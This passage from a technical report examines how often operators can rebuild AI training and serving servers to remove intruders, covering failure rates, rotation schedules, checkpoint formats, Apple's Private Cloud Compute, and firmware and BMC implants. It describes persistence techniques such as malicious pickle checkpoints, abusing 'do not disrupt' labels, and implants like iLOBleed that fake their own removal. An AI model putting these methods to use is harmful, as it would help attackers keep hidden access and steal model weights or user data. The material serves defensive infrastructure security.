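| Run | GPUs | Interruptions a day | Interruptions a day per 1,000 servers | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 8.6 | 4.2 | Over 90% |
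| A later recurring job at Meta | About 32,000 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 95–97% |
| ByteDance, a model with over 70 billion parameters | 9,600 | 1.9 | 1.6 | Up to 97% |
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 77% |

Beam's figure counts as lost time the 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work. Before the last fifth of the run's steps, the engineers stopped it and installed all the infrastructure fixes they had collected. Useful time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, so a planned stop can recover more time than it takes.

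Failures become more frequent as runs use more GPUs, but estimates of the rate differ. Salpekar and colleagues expect one failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. If each server failed at the same rate as in Meta's 32,000-GPU cluster, the interval at that size would be about 50 minutes. *Leto* (2026) uses a projection of one failure every 14 minutes for 131,072 GPUs. At that rate, even an 88-second recovery would take up more than 10% of the time.

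An operator could use these stops to rebuild servers. The Llama 3 run had 2,048 servers and stopped about 60 times a week. If Meta had swapped in 34 freshly rebuilt servers at each stop, it would have replaced the whole fleet every week without adding a stop. ByteDance's run had 1,200 servers but stopped only about 14 times a week, so it would have needed to swap nearly 90 each time. A more reliable run stops less often, so its operator may have to schedule some stops just for rebuilding.

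Operators also have to choose which servers to swap, because replacing only the faulty ones would leave most of the fleet untouched. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, examined 73 days of records from 63 servers. Three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. If those operators had rebuilt servers only when they excluded them, they would have cleaned the same three repeatedly while an intruder on a healthy server remained. A better rule is to swap the servers that have gone longest without a rebuild, along with any that have failed.

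### Restarting a job without rebuilding the host

The 466 interruptions may not have removed anything from any server's disk. Restarting a job ends the training program and starts it again, usually in a container, on the same operating system as before, so an intruder's foothold on the host survives.

Under Lablup's rules for GPU faults, its software restarts the training session after a memory error in the program. Faults in the links between GPUs need a GPU reset, and a GPU that has dropped off its server needs a reboot of the whole machine. None of these repairs reinstalls the operating system.

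Engineers also try to change as little as possible at each restart, because a change can introduce a new fault. ByteRobust can replace the training code inside existing containers without deleting their writable layers. When it evicts a faulty machine, the others "continue exactly as before", which Wan and colleagues count as an advantage. Leaving the other machines unchanged makes it easier to find the cause of a fault, but it also lets an intruder on one of them keep his foothold.

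The fastest methods prepare a spare server in advance. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Alibaba and Harvard that can do this while the job runs.

| Method | GPUs | Time the run stops | Which servers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, restart of the whole job | 98,000 | About 10 minutes | Failed ones |
| Beam, typical recovery | 6,144 | 9.7 minutes | Varies |
| A cloud provider, typical restart | 8,192 | 6.5 minutes | Failed ones |
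| ByteDance, stop and reallocate every machine | 16,384 | 12.8 minutes for scheduling alone | Possibly all |
| ByteDance, new code in existing containers | 16,384 | 65 seconds | None |
| TrainMover, planned swap | 1,024 | Under 20 seconds | Chosen ones |

Even replacing servers during a run removes an intruder only from the machines that leave, and only if someone reimages them before they return. If a server left the job last week with a foothold on its disk and has sat in the spare pool since, it brings that foothold back when it rejoins.

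### Stopping everything or rotating through spares

An operator can rebuild every server between runs, stop the run at a checkpoint and rebuild them all, or rotate them through a pool of spares while training continues.

Rebuilding machines between runs takes no time away from training, but the refresh interval is then as long as the run. In a 54-day run, an intruder who arrives in the first week has nearly seven weeks to copy checkpoints as the model improves.

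Stopping the whole run for one hour a week uses 0.6% of the time, or 16,384 GPU-hours a week on a run the size of Llama 3. Rebuilding may take longer than an hour, though. Meta (2024) reports that the lower-level software on its training servers often takes hours to install and configure or needs a reboot. If rebuilding took four hours, the lost time would rise to 2.4%. Servers that load a read-only system over the network could return much sooner, because a reboot completes most of their rebuild.

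A full stop also puts a heavy load on shared equipment. All 2,048 servers would fetch their image at about the same time and then load the checkpoint together. Lablup and its partners found a storage bottleneck with about 60 servers that tests on two to four had not revealed, so a rebuild may run more slowly on all the machines than it did on a few. Starting or stopping a large job can change the power a data centre draws by tens of megawatts at once, which Meta describes as a strain on the grid.

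Rotation avoids the full stop but needs spare servers. To swap 34 servers at each of the 60 stops each week, the operator needs 34 clean spares ready every time. If the spares do nothing else, they use up 45,696 GPU-hours a week, nearly three times as many as a one-hour full stop. Rotation therefore saves GPU-hours only if a full rebuild would take more than about 2.8 hours, or if the spares would exist anyway.

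Many operators keep spares for failures. Alibaba reserves 6% of its GPUs, according to Lao and colleagues, which would be 123 servers for a fleet of 2,048. ByteDance keeps far fewer. It uses failure rates to estimate how many machines are likely to fail together, then keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which came to four for 1,024 machines. A pool of that size is enough for isolated failures but much too small for weekly rotation, which also has to allow time for rebuilding. Stops on the Llama 3 run came 2.8 hours apart on average, so if a batch of servers takes six hours to rebuild, the operator needs about three batches in the pool.

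The schedules differ most against an intruder who moves between servers. The table covers only the training servers and assumes that each rebuild removes every foothold on them.

| Schedule | Cost on a run the size of Llama 3 | Intruder who stays on one server | Intruder who moves between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild everything between runs | No training time | Can stay up to 54 days | Can spread for up to 54 days, then loses every server at once |
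| Stop and rebuild everything weekly | 0.6% for each hour stopped | Can stay up to 7 days | Can spread for up to 7 days, then loses every server at once |
| Rotate the whole fleet weekly | 1.7% in spares, if they are additional | Can stay up to 7 days | Can stay for the whole run if he moves fast enough |

Under the earlier spread model, weekly rotation fails if an intruder needs less than 3.5 days to take over each new server. Intruders would probably need less than that in a training cluster, because the servers run identical software, accept connections from one another, and often use the same storage credentials. The full stop works only if the operator has every server off at the same time and also cleans the control plane.

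The weekly full stop is therefore better for removing intruders, and often cheaper. Rotation is useful for installing patches without delay and for removing an intruder who is confined to one server. An operator could use both, rotating servers throughout the run and doing a full stop every few weeks or whenever a break-in is suspected.

### Updating hosts under a running job

Meta already upgrades its servers in rotation, using a process it calls maintenance trains. It takes a small group of servers out of production, installs every upgrade that applies to them, returns them, and moves on to the next group. Meta guarantees that it will reach every server within a set time, but doesn't say how long that is. All the other groups keep running, so the teams that use the cluster know how much capacity they will have.

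Larger groups of machines interrupt jobs fewer times per cycle but leave more capacity idle. Interruptions set AI jobs back significantly, and Meta worked with its AI teams to choose a group size for these jobs.

During a cycle, servers in the same cluster can run different versions of low-level software such as drivers. Meta keeps everything inside the job's container the same on all servers, including the CUDA library that programs use to run calculations on GPUs. An operator who reimages hosts gradually would also have to keep the container the same on every host, and check that the old and new images produce the same results.

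These trains install upgrades without rebuilding servers from a known-good image, so, like any patch, they can leave an intruder's foothold in place. But Meta has already built most of the scheduling that regular reimaging would need. Its planning software, OpsPlanner, can keep a host out of production until it has the right upgrades. An operator could also require the host to be reimaged before it returns, and could rewrite its firmware while it is out.

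Two of Meta's rules for its maintenance trains could leave a compromised server without a rebuild for longer than scheduled. The trains avoid interrupting some AI services where possible, and a long training run is an obvious candidate for this exemption. They also stop automatically when too few spare servers remain. Both rules protect capacity, but operators would need a firm maximum interval between rebuilds that no job can extend.

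TrainMover does something similar when it replaces a server within a single job. While the old server continues to train, its replacement runs a practice training step, using recorded data in place of messages from other servers. This triggers the slow start-up work, such as reserving memory and preparing programs for the GPU. The replacement also prepares its network connections. When it is ready, the job finishes its current step and pauses, the old server sends the latest state to the new one, and the new one takes its place. Only the connections to the replaced server have to change.

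In tests by Lao and colleagues, planned swaps on 1,024 GPUs took less than 20 seconds. On 32 GPUs, the pause stayed below about six seconds even when they replaced a third of the GPUs at once, so swapping 34 servers may not take much longer than swapping one. At 20 seconds each, 60 swaps a week would pause training for 0.2% of the time, though the cluster would also need spare servers. The results for larger clusters are projections, and the tests didn't include reimaging the servers that were removed.

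### Letting part of the fleet leave

Other methods let the rest of the run continue while some machines are offline. Meta's *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes dividing the fleet into groups that each train a full copy of the model and exchange results only at the end of each step. When a machine fails, its group shuts down and the others continue.

Salpekar and colleagues tested shutting down part of a training run on about 98,000 GPUs, split into 12 groups, or replicas, of 8,192 GPUs each. When they shut down one replica, the other 11 waited 60 seconds for it, then reconnected without it and repeated the training step. They then continued to train at the same speed per GPU.

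A returning replica has to catch up with the others, which in ordinary systems would keep moving ahead while it copied their state. Meta's method avoids this by letting the replica rejoin during a training step. Suppose the healthy replicas are about to train step 100. While they work, the returning replica copies the state from the end of step 99, then contributes zero to the combined result. It receives the same total as the others and applies the same update, so all 12 replicas match after step 100.

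Salpekar and colleagues put the total delay at three minutes, compared with ten for restarting the whole job. With a failure every 18 minutes, the run would then spend eight minutes at full strength and seven at eleven-twelfths, making 80% of the time useful instead of 44%. But the three-minute total depends on two fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. The test run stopped for about three minutes when the replica left and another 100 seconds when it returned, and with those delays the useful share would be about 72%.

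An operator could use the method to rebuild one replica of 1,024 servers at a time, but this would lose more training time than stopping the whole cluster. If each of the 12 replicas spends an hour a week offline, together they lose as much as the whole cluster would in an hour. Removing and returning the replicas adds 36 to 56 minutes of delay, which brings the total to about 1% of the week. Stopping the whole cluster for an hour, followed by a ten-minute restart, loses 0.7%. The replica method saves time when a failure affects one server, but a full rebuild takes every server offline anyway.

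Rebuilding one replica at a time keeps the run going throughout, which is useful if stopping the whole cluster would strain the power supply. The effect on the model is probably small. With 20-second steps and one replica away for an hour at a time, about 7% of a week's steps would have a replica missing. In smaller tests on 256 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues removed replicas for 4,000 steps at a time and found no clear difference in the finished models. They ran the full-size system only once, briefly, because such tests are expensive.

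Rebuilding one replica at a time removes an intruder only if he cannot move between replicas. Meta spread its 12 replicas over four data-centre buildings, so some physical boundaries already exist. But the replicas have to exchange results at every step, and a replica that rejoins after a rebuild fetches the model's state from servers that are still training. The operator would have to allow this traffic, block all other traffic between replicas, and give each replica its own credentials.

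### What rebuilt servers load from the old run

A rebuilt server rejoins the same run, so it has to load files that servers wrote before the rebuild. An intruder can use those files to return even if the operator reimaged the whole fleet at once.

A checkpoint can carry code. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has traditionally saved checkpoints with pickle, a standard way of saving data in Python, the language used for most AI training. A pickle file contains instructions for reconstructing the saved objects, and these can include running a function chosen by the file's author. If an intruder can change the stored file, every server that loads it without restrictions runs the intruder's commands with the training job's permissions. A single altered file could put the intruder back on all 2,048 servers minutes after a full rebuild.

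Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch by default blocks most functions from running while it loads a file. Programmers can turn this protection off, and some older training code requires this. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but a flaw in them let a specially made file bypass it.

A safer choice is a format that holds only data. A file in Hugging Face's safetensors format begins with details such as the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader only copies numbers into memory and doesn't follow any instructions from the file. It could still have a flaw, but it does far less than a pickle loader. Safetensors stores only arrays of numbers, so the run's settings and its position in the training data need another data-only format. Operators should check every file in a checkpoint, because a single pickle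 file could run an intruder's code on the rebuilt machine.

Data-only checkpoints prevent an intruder from returning through the file but not from changing the model. The operator can sign each checkpoint when a server writes it, which reveals any later change in storage but doesn't help if the intruder controls that server. Meta once traced a sudden jump in 32 of a model's two trillion parameters to a faulty machine because the jump was enormous. A deliberate change could be much smaller and harder to trace. Discarding two weeks of checkpoints from a run the size of Llama 3 would mean repeating about 5.5 million GPU-hours of work.

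Fast recovery methods make it harder to know where the training state came from. ByteRobust keeps checkpoints in the memory and local disks of other training machines, and TrainMover copies the state directly from the server being replaced. During a rotation, a clean server may load its state from a compromised one, so the program that receives it should accept only numbers of the expected size. Before stopping the whole run to rebuild the machines, the operator must write a complete checkpoint to separate storage, because the rebuild erases the copies on the training machines.

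Training jobs often start from scripts in a shared folder and install Python packages from a shared cache. If an intruder can alter either, each rebuilt server runs the altered code when the job starts. Operators can put the scripts and packages into the signed image and give training servers read-only access to shared folders. They can make one separate folder writable for checkpoints and block the servers from changing finished ones.

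This is difficult because researchers keep changing the code during a run. Over three months, ByteDance recorded 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data across all its training jobs. ByteRobust usually holds less urgent changes until the next failure, or for 24 hours if nothing fails, and then installs them. It records every change in a database, so investigators could later see what it installed. But an intruder who can submit a change to the training code doesn't need access to any server, because the operator's system will install the code on all of them. A second person should therefore approve each change before it reaches the run.

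## How can machines be rebuilt while a model is served around the clock?

A service with users in every time zone can't pause for an hour while its machines are rebuilt. But a company that serves an AI model usually runs many copies of it, and each copy can answer requests without the others. Operators therefore use a rolling rebuild, working through the fleet a few servers at a time while the other copies keep running. Removing a server from a training run usually stops all the others, but operators can pause training for that long.

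### One server's turn

Users' requests first reach a load balancer, a program or device that divides them among the servers. To rebuild a server, the operator first drains it, which means telling the load balancer to send it no new requests and waiting for it to finish those it already has. Once the server is idle, or a time limit has passed, the operator reimages it and loads the model's weights into its GPUs. Before returning the server to service, the operator sends it test prompts and compares its answers with those of a server known to work, because a badly rebuilt server may still answer requests, for example with an old version of the model.

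Karpenter, a program that adds and removes hosts in Kubernetes clusters, automates much of this. According to its *Disruption* page, Karpenter marks a host so that Kubernetes starts nothing new there, then starts any replacement needed and waits until the replacement is ready. It then moves the containers off the old host and deletes the host.

During a rolling rebuild, an intruder can move from servers not yet rebuilt to those already clean, as described earlier. Operators can limit this more easily in a serving fleet than in a training cluster, because separate copies of a model rarely need to connect to each other. But all the copies accept requests from the same users, so an intruder who got in through a malicious request can send it again to every rebuilt server until somebody fixes the flaw it exploits.

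### Why large models are slow to restart

A large model is slow to start because its weights take up hundreds of gigabytes and the serving software needs further setup before it can answer requests. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured start-up times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. These times don't include reinstalling or starting the host.

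Reading the weights is only part of the delay. With a 30-billion-parameter model, vLLM, a widely used serving program, took 26 seconds to start its processes, 58 to load the model and 23 to prepare the GPUs for requests. Yuan and colleagues shortened the startup by doing more of the work in parallel and reading the weights in large blocks instead of one array at a time. Their version was up to 7.2 times as fast to start as the standard programs.

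*Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) found that vLLM took about 20 seconds to start a model with three billion parameters. Only about one second of that was spent loading the weights, which were already in the server's main memory. A rebuilt server would take longer because it must first read the weights into memory. Start-up time also varied more than fourfold across nine releases of vLLM, so operators should measure it on the version they use.

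Weights can move between machines much faster. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes sending models of up to a trillion parameters from 256 training GPUs to 128 serving GPUs in 1.3 seconds, a job that takes existing software tens to hundreds of seconds. But those serving machines are already running and only need new weights. *FlashBoot* (2026) claims loading times under a second for servers that are starting up. Such methods help most when an operator restarts only the serving program. In a full rebuild, erasing the disk and installing the system can easily take longer than loading the weights.

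An operator could save time by keeping the weights on a disk that the rebuild doesn't erase. But an intruder could have changed that disk, so the weights need a signature check and a data-only format, as checkpoints do.

A very large model may not fit on one server, so several servers each hold a part and together run one copy. Removing any of them stops that copy. Suppose four servers share a model and each takes 30 minutes to rebuild. Rebuilding them one after another would stop the copy for two hours, while rebuilding them all at once would stop it for 30 minutes.

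**Saved conversation state.** As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) in GPU memory, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for the next reply. Engineers call this store the KV cache. The dimensions that Kabakibo and colleagues list for a three-billion-parameter Llama model imply a cache of about 115 kilobytes per token, at two bytes per number. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would need 11.5 gigabytes, nearly twice as much as the model's weights.

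Rebuilding the server destroys this cache. Another server can continue the conversation if the service has kept the text elsewhere, but it has to read all of the text again. Yuan and colleagues report that running models take between 0.08 and 0.81 seconds to begin answering a request of 1,000 pieces. At the same speed, 100,000 pieces would take between 8 and 81 seconds. One user might not mind that delay, but hundreds of long conversations arriving at once would slow the remaining servers for everyone. The operator can avoid this by moving conversations gradually.

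An AI agent may work for hours, but it normally sends the model a separate request for each step, so operators can take a model server offline once it finishes the current step. The sandbox where the agent runs commands and keeps files is harder to move. Copying the whole sandbox to a new host preserves the agent's work, but also any malicious program inside. Operators can run sandboxes on separate hosts from the model, so that a long session doesn't delay rebuilding the servers that hold the model's weights. They can also limit session length and copy only the files the user needs.

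### How much spare capacity rebuilding needs

If each server is out of service for R hours in every T hours, the average share of the fleet out of service is R/T. R might be half an hour: five minutes to drain the server, 15 to reimage it, five to load a very large model and five to test it. Loading the model five times as fast would shorten this only to 26 minutes.

| Time out of service | Hourly refresh | Daily | Weekly | Every 30 days |
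|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, for restarting the serving program | 8.3% | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 30 minutes, for the rebuild in the example | 50% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| 4 hours, for a slow installation | Impossible | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

If each rebuild takes 30 minutes, a service that needs 1,000 working servers would need about 21 extra to rebuild every server daily, or three to rebuild weekly. Hourly rebuilds would require another 1,000, because half the fleet would always be out of service. Many operators can afford daily rebuilds if each one takes about half an hour, but they are much less affordable if installation takes hours, as it often does on Meta's training servers.

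The averages are misleading for small services. If a service has five copies of a model, taking one out removes 20% of its capacity for half an hour, however rarely this happens. The operator needs a whole spare copy for that half hour, or has to rebuild at a time when four copies are enough.

Quieter times are common. Kabakibo and colleagues examined public records of requests to AI services and found that the busiest periods had two to 20 times the average traffic. An operator who keeps enough servers for the busiest period can rebuild many of them at quieter times without buying spares. The operator should choose the night at random so that an intruder can't learn the schedule.

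Many services also add servers when traffic rises and delete them when it falls. Servers added each morning and deleted each evening are replaced daily. The servers that stay on overnight may run for months, so the operator still needs to set a maximum age for every server.

### New servers first, or the old ones first

An operator can rebuild each server in place or start clean servers before removing old ones, which engineers call surge capacity. Surge capacity keeps the service at full strength, and the old servers are still working if the new ones fail their tests. But it needs free machines, and GPUs are often scarce. An operator with a fixed number of physical servers can do the same with a pool of clean spares, as in a training run.

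Rebuilding in place needs no extra machines, but the service loses capacity during each rebuild. Karpenter normally starts the replacement before deleting the old machine, which doesn't work if a customer has reserved a fixed number of machines and is using them all. Version 1.15 added an experimental option to delete the old machine first. According to Karpenter, anything else with access to the reservation could then take the freed slot and leave the service one machine short indefinitely.

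A faulty image is also more dangerous when old servers are removed before their replacements are running. Karpenter can keep deleting working hosts while their replacements fail to start, because it limits how many hosts it removes at once, not how many are missing. Its documentation recommends removing one host at a time and testing new images on a separate group of hosts. An operator could also make the whole process stop automatically after one failure.

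### Limits that cloud platforms already set

Some platforms replace hosts after a fixed time without the customer asking. Karpenter does this after 30 days by default. In EKS Auto Mode, Amazon's service for managing the hosts in a Kubernetes cluster, AWS terminates hosts that reach the 21-day limit. Microsoft's *Node auto provisioning disruption policies* gives seven days as an example setting for Azure.

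| Maximum age | Where it applies | Share of time compromised, with one break-in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Karpenter's default | 37% |
| 21 days | Fixed limit on EKS Auto Mode | 28% |
| 7 days | Microsoft's example | 11% |

The last column uses the earlier exposure formula and assumes each replacement removes the intruder. None of these limits would prevent the 22-hour theft of a terabyte of weights in the earlier example. They are more useful for making sure hosts receive patches. AWS re:Post's *EKS Auto Mode and maintenance window for "Drifted" nodes* describes the 21-day limit as a security measure and notes that new images sometimes come out weekly. A customer who installs every new image would replace hosts well before they reached the limit.

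According to AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane*, the service encrypts each host's system and data volumes and sets them to be deleted when the host is replaced. Storage that the customer attaches separately can remain after the host is gone.

A maximum age for hosts can take too many of them out of service at once. Karpenter limits simultaneous replacements to 10% of hosts by default, but that limit doesn't apply to hosts that have reached their maximum age, and Karpenter starts draining them without waiting for new ones. If an operator rebuilds a whole fleet after a break-in, all the hosts may reach a 30-day maximum age together. The operator can spread out the replacements by giving groups of hosts different maximum ages, and can protect the service by setting a minimum number of copies that must keep running.

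A host can stay long past its age limit if something on it blocks draining. Kubernetes users can label a program "do not disrupt", which can delay removal indefinitely, according to Karpenter's documentation. An intruder with permission to add the label could use it to keep his access. The operator can set a grace period, after which Karpenter removes the host anyway. With a 30-day limit and a one-hour grace period, the host begins draining after 30 days and is removed within the next hour.

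When these services run on rented cloud capacity, they all replace virtual machines and leave the physical host unchanged. An intruder who has reached the host, for example through Januscape, keeps access. AWS is responsible for the virtualisation layer and everything below it. Customers have to rely on the cloud company to refresh the host, or rent whole physical servers and agree on who reinstalls them.

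### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. PCC is mainly meant to protect users' data, but its design also makes it hard for an intruder to stay. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers, called nodes, that run a reduced version of the software used on Apple's devices. A node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node, and nobody can add code while the node is running.

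Each node has a data volume for temporary files. At every restart, a security processor called the Secure Enclave generates new random encryption keys for this volume and doesn't keep the old ones, so anything the node wrote there earlier becomes unreadable, including any file an intruder left. As on other read-only systems, a restart can therefore replace most reimaging, but it doesn't rewrite the firmware.

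PCC also deletes user data between restarts. The program that answers a request deletes the user's data when it finishes, and the node periodically replaces the memory areas, or address spaces, that handled such data, in case some remained by mistake. Replacing them should also remove an intruder's code from those programs. Apple doesn't say in its description how often nodes restart or replace these memory areas, so readers can't calculate from it how long an intruder would have.

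Administrators have no remote login or debugging tools on a node, and only logs and measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave it. Users' devices encrypt each request for a small set of nodes, so an intruder on one node can read only a small part of the traffic. Limiting each request to a few nodes doesn't protect a model's weights in the same way, because an intruder needs only one complete copy of them.

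*PCC* (2024), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, argues that a server that only answers requests can work without keeping data, but that this is probably impossible for training.

### What outsiders can check

Apple records all the software it approves for PCC in a public log that nobody can alter without detection. A user's device sends a request only to nodes that prove they are running software in the log. Apple also promises to publish each software image within 90 days of adding it to the log, so users may depend on an image for weeks before researchers can examine it. Researchers can run a version of the image on a Mac.

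In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) compared Apple's documentation with how the service behaved. They confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol and that the service's answers don't depend on earlier requests. But they could use a supposedly one-time access token two to five times, and the nodes skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code. Neither flaw let them use the service without valid credentials or keep access to a node, but the flaws show that the published code isn't a complete guide to what the service does.

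Researchers also can't confirm that the published programs match their source code by rebuilding them, because Apple has released only part of the source. *They don't care about this* (2026), a survey of systems that protect data with special hardware, found that few of them allow this kind of check. Even a perfect match would prove only which program is running and, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out, not that the program follows a particular security policy.

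In June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's cloud, with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes shared serving software that the system replaces after a short time, again without saying how short. The keys that decrypt requests are in a separate virtual machine, which has encrypted memory and receives no outside input. An intruder who breaks into the serving software would still have to reach that virtual machine to steal the keys. Apple planned to introduce the full set of protections gradually over the summer, so the announcement does not show that all of them were working from the start.

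In this version, Apple's users must trust hardware and firmware from more suppliers. To reduce the risk, Apple keeps a permanent record of the machines in the fleet. For parts that could leak users' data, it also requires proof of what software is running, and that proof must come from security components made by at least two independent companies.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for Google's own models. Google calls it "ephemeral by design", meaning that the system discards each user's data when the session ends. Discarding this data doesn't remove an intruder from a server's memory. If the server ran for a year without restarting, the intruder could read each new conversation during that time. Google doesn't give a schedule for restarting or reinstalling its servers.

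Like Apple, Google removes remote command access and requires servers to prove what they are running before they receive keys. It publishes hashes of its programs, but at launch it was still planning to let outside experts inspect the servers' proof. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days reviewing the service for Google. The review left out the AMD-based platform that protects the service's ordinary processors, so it doesn't show whether an intruder could persist there.

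### Parts that usually stay in place

Operators often rebuild model servers but leave some other machines running for months, such as load balancers, because every request passes through them. In many services the load balancer also decrypts the requests, so an intruder there can read users' conversations without touching a model server. Apple's load balancers don't have the keys to decrypt requests. A load balancer stores little that the service can't recreate, so an operator with two or more can rebuild them one at a time. If they are appliances that run the manufacturer's own software, the operator also needs a way to reinstall that software.

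Key servers are harder to replace because they store encryption keys that the service can't lose. Suppose a developer encrypts the stored weights, and each rebuilt server needs a key server's approval to decrypt them. An intruder who controls the key server could approve his own machine. The developer can keep the keys in dedicated security hardware and rebuild the key server's software around it.

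Weight storage may be the most valuable target. It holds complete copies of the models, sometimes including unreleased ones, and every rebuilt server reads from it. Rebuilding servers more often also creates more large transfers, which makes a theft harder to notice. The operator can let each server download only its assigned model, and only during a scheduled rebuild. The operator can also rebuild the storage servers' operating systems while keeping the encrypted files, then check the files' hashes before any model server loads them.

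Logging servers have to keep a machine's records after that machine is rebuilt. These records may include users' conversations, passwords that programs logged by mistake, and details of the rebuild schedule. An operator can send the records to storage that allows additions but no changes, and rebuild the programs that collect and search them as often as the rest of the fleet.

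## How do implants in firmware, management controllers and network cards survive a rebuild?

Besides its main processor, a server has small processors on its motherboard, network card, drives and GPUs, each running firmware from memory chips on the same part. Reimaging normally writes only to the disks, so an intruder who has put malicious code, called an implant, into one of those firmware chips still has a foothold after the rebuild.

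The intruder can then undo the rebuild. An implant that runs before the operating system can alter the system as it loads, and one on a card that can write to the server's memory can change programs while they run. The last column of this table is based on public reports, so "none known" doesn't mean that none exist.

| Part | Where its code sits | What the code can reach | Implants in real attacks |
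|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | A flash chip on the motherboard | The operating system as it starts | Yes |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Its own flash chip | Power, startup settings, installation images and often other firmware | Yes |
| Network card or data processing unit | Flash memory on the card | Network traffic and often the server's memory | None known, only laboratory demonstrations |
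| Drive | A chip on the drive or a reserved area of the disk | Everything the server reads from that drive | Yes |
| GPU | A flash chip on the card | The model in the GPU's memory | None known |

### Boot firmware and bootkits

Boot firmware is the first code the main processor runs when a server starts. On modern machines it follows a standard called UEFI. It prepares the hardware, finds the operating system and starts it, so an implant in the firmware runs before any security software.

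Investigators have found such implants on victims' computers. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, which it linked to Sednit, a group with suspected ties to Russian military intelligence. LoJax put its program back into Windows when the computer started, so neither reinstalling Windows nor replacing the disk removed it. In 2022 the security company Kaspersky reported MoonBounce, which it had seen on a single machine. MoonBounce altered an existing part of the boot firmware and then ran only in memory, so it left no trace on the disk.

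Matrosov and Pagani (2026), in *Broken Trust*, report that 98% of the UEFI boot firmware released in 2025 had at least one high-severity flaw, based on a collection of 80,000 firmware images. They work for Binarly, which sells firmware scanning. The figure counts flaws rather than implants, and an attacker often needs full control of the operating system before he can exploit a flaw.

Many bootkits, which are programs that take over a computer's startup, are much easier to remove because they are on the disk. *UEFI Bootkit* (Isaac, 2025) reports that one bootkit, BlackLotus, got past Secure Boot through a known flaw. ESET discovered another, HybridPetya, on a site for sharing malware samples. Both run very early, but from the boot partition, so a rebuild removes them if it includes that partition.

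Erasing the disk doesn't fix the flaw that let a bootkit in. Some bootkits start through old programs that still carry a valid signature, and the firmware blocks those programs only if its list of banned programs is up to date. In 2025 Microsoft added 14 entries to that list to address one such flaw. Ordinary reimaging doesn't change the list or other Secure Boot settings, so a rebuilt server can still accept the same bootkit.

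Installing new software on a firewall or other appliance is not always equivalent to wiping a server's disk. In September 2025 Cisco and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers had put a bootkit on older Cisco firewalls that lacked Secure Boot. It survived restarts and software upgrades. Upgrading the firewall would have replaced the operating system but not the code that started it. The BRICKSTORM intruders also favoured such appliances.

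### The computer that often does the reimaging

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer on the server's motherboard, with its own processor, memory, flash chip and user accounts. Administrators use it to remotely switch the server on and off, see its screen and repair it. HPE's version is called iLO, and Dell's is called iDRAC.

*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) explains why the usual ways of cleaning a server don't affect its BMC. Reinstalling the operating system writes only to the server's disk, and replacing the disk doesn't help because the BMC has its own flash chip. Switching the server off doesn't stop the BMC, which draws power whenever the machine is plugged in. Moore co-founded runZero, which sells tools for finding such devices on a network.

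An intruder on the server can often reach the BMC without using the network. A built-in channel lets the operating system send commands to the BMC, and on many models anyone with full administrator rights on the server can use this channel to add a BMC account or rewrite the BMC's firmware without a BMC password. If an intruder takes control of the BMC before the server is rebuilt, he can use it afterward to reinstall the programs that the rebuild erased from the disk.

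An intruder who controls the BMC can use it to reach the server in several ways. The BMC can attach a disk image to the server as if someone had plugged in a USB stick, then restart the server from that image. On some Dell servers, the BMC supplies small virtual disks whose contents the main processor runs before any operating system loads. Moore describes this as part of the normal design, available to an intruder who controls the BMC. On HPE's iLO 4, the BMC can also read and write part of the server's memory while the server runs, without the operating system seeing it.

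In one security test, NVIDIA found that a BMC could write directly to the flash chip that holds the server's boot firmware. The testers used this access to turn off Secure Boot, which is meant to stop altered software from starting. An intruder who controlled that BMC could do the same.

Operators of large fleets often use the BMC to reimage servers, and SecurityBrief lists operating system installation and system recovery among the BMC's tasks. A program tells the BMC to restart the server from an installation image, which then overwrites the disk. An intruder who controls the BMC can supply a different image, or let the right one install and then alter the installed system. In both cases, the operator's records would show a successful rebuild.

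### An implant that faked its own removal

iLOBleed is the clearest public example of a BMC implant in a real attack. The Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported it in 2021, on HPE servers with iLO 4, where it had been since about 2020. The intruders could use it to wipe the server's disks on command, and it survived reinstallation of the operating system.

When an administrator tried to upgrade the BMC's firmware, iLOBleed simulated the upgrade and remained installed. Administrators normally confirm an upgrade by checking the version number the BMC reports, and the implant could make that number match the new version. The same problem affects any firmware check that relies on the suspect component.

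An intruder may be able to persist through a BMC's settings without altering its firmware. Moore found that some BMCs accept a settings backup without checking who made it, and that an attacker could use such a file to make the BMC run a program at every start. He confirmed this on about four generations of hardware, and resetting the BMC didn't remove the program. An operator who rewrites the firmware but keeps the old settings might therefore leave the program in place.

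### Cloudborne and rented servers

A company that rents a bare-metal server gets a whole physical machine instead of a virtual one. When the rental ends, the cloud provider wipes the disks and rents the machine to another customer. Many AI developers rent GPU servers this way because they lose no performance to a hypervisor.

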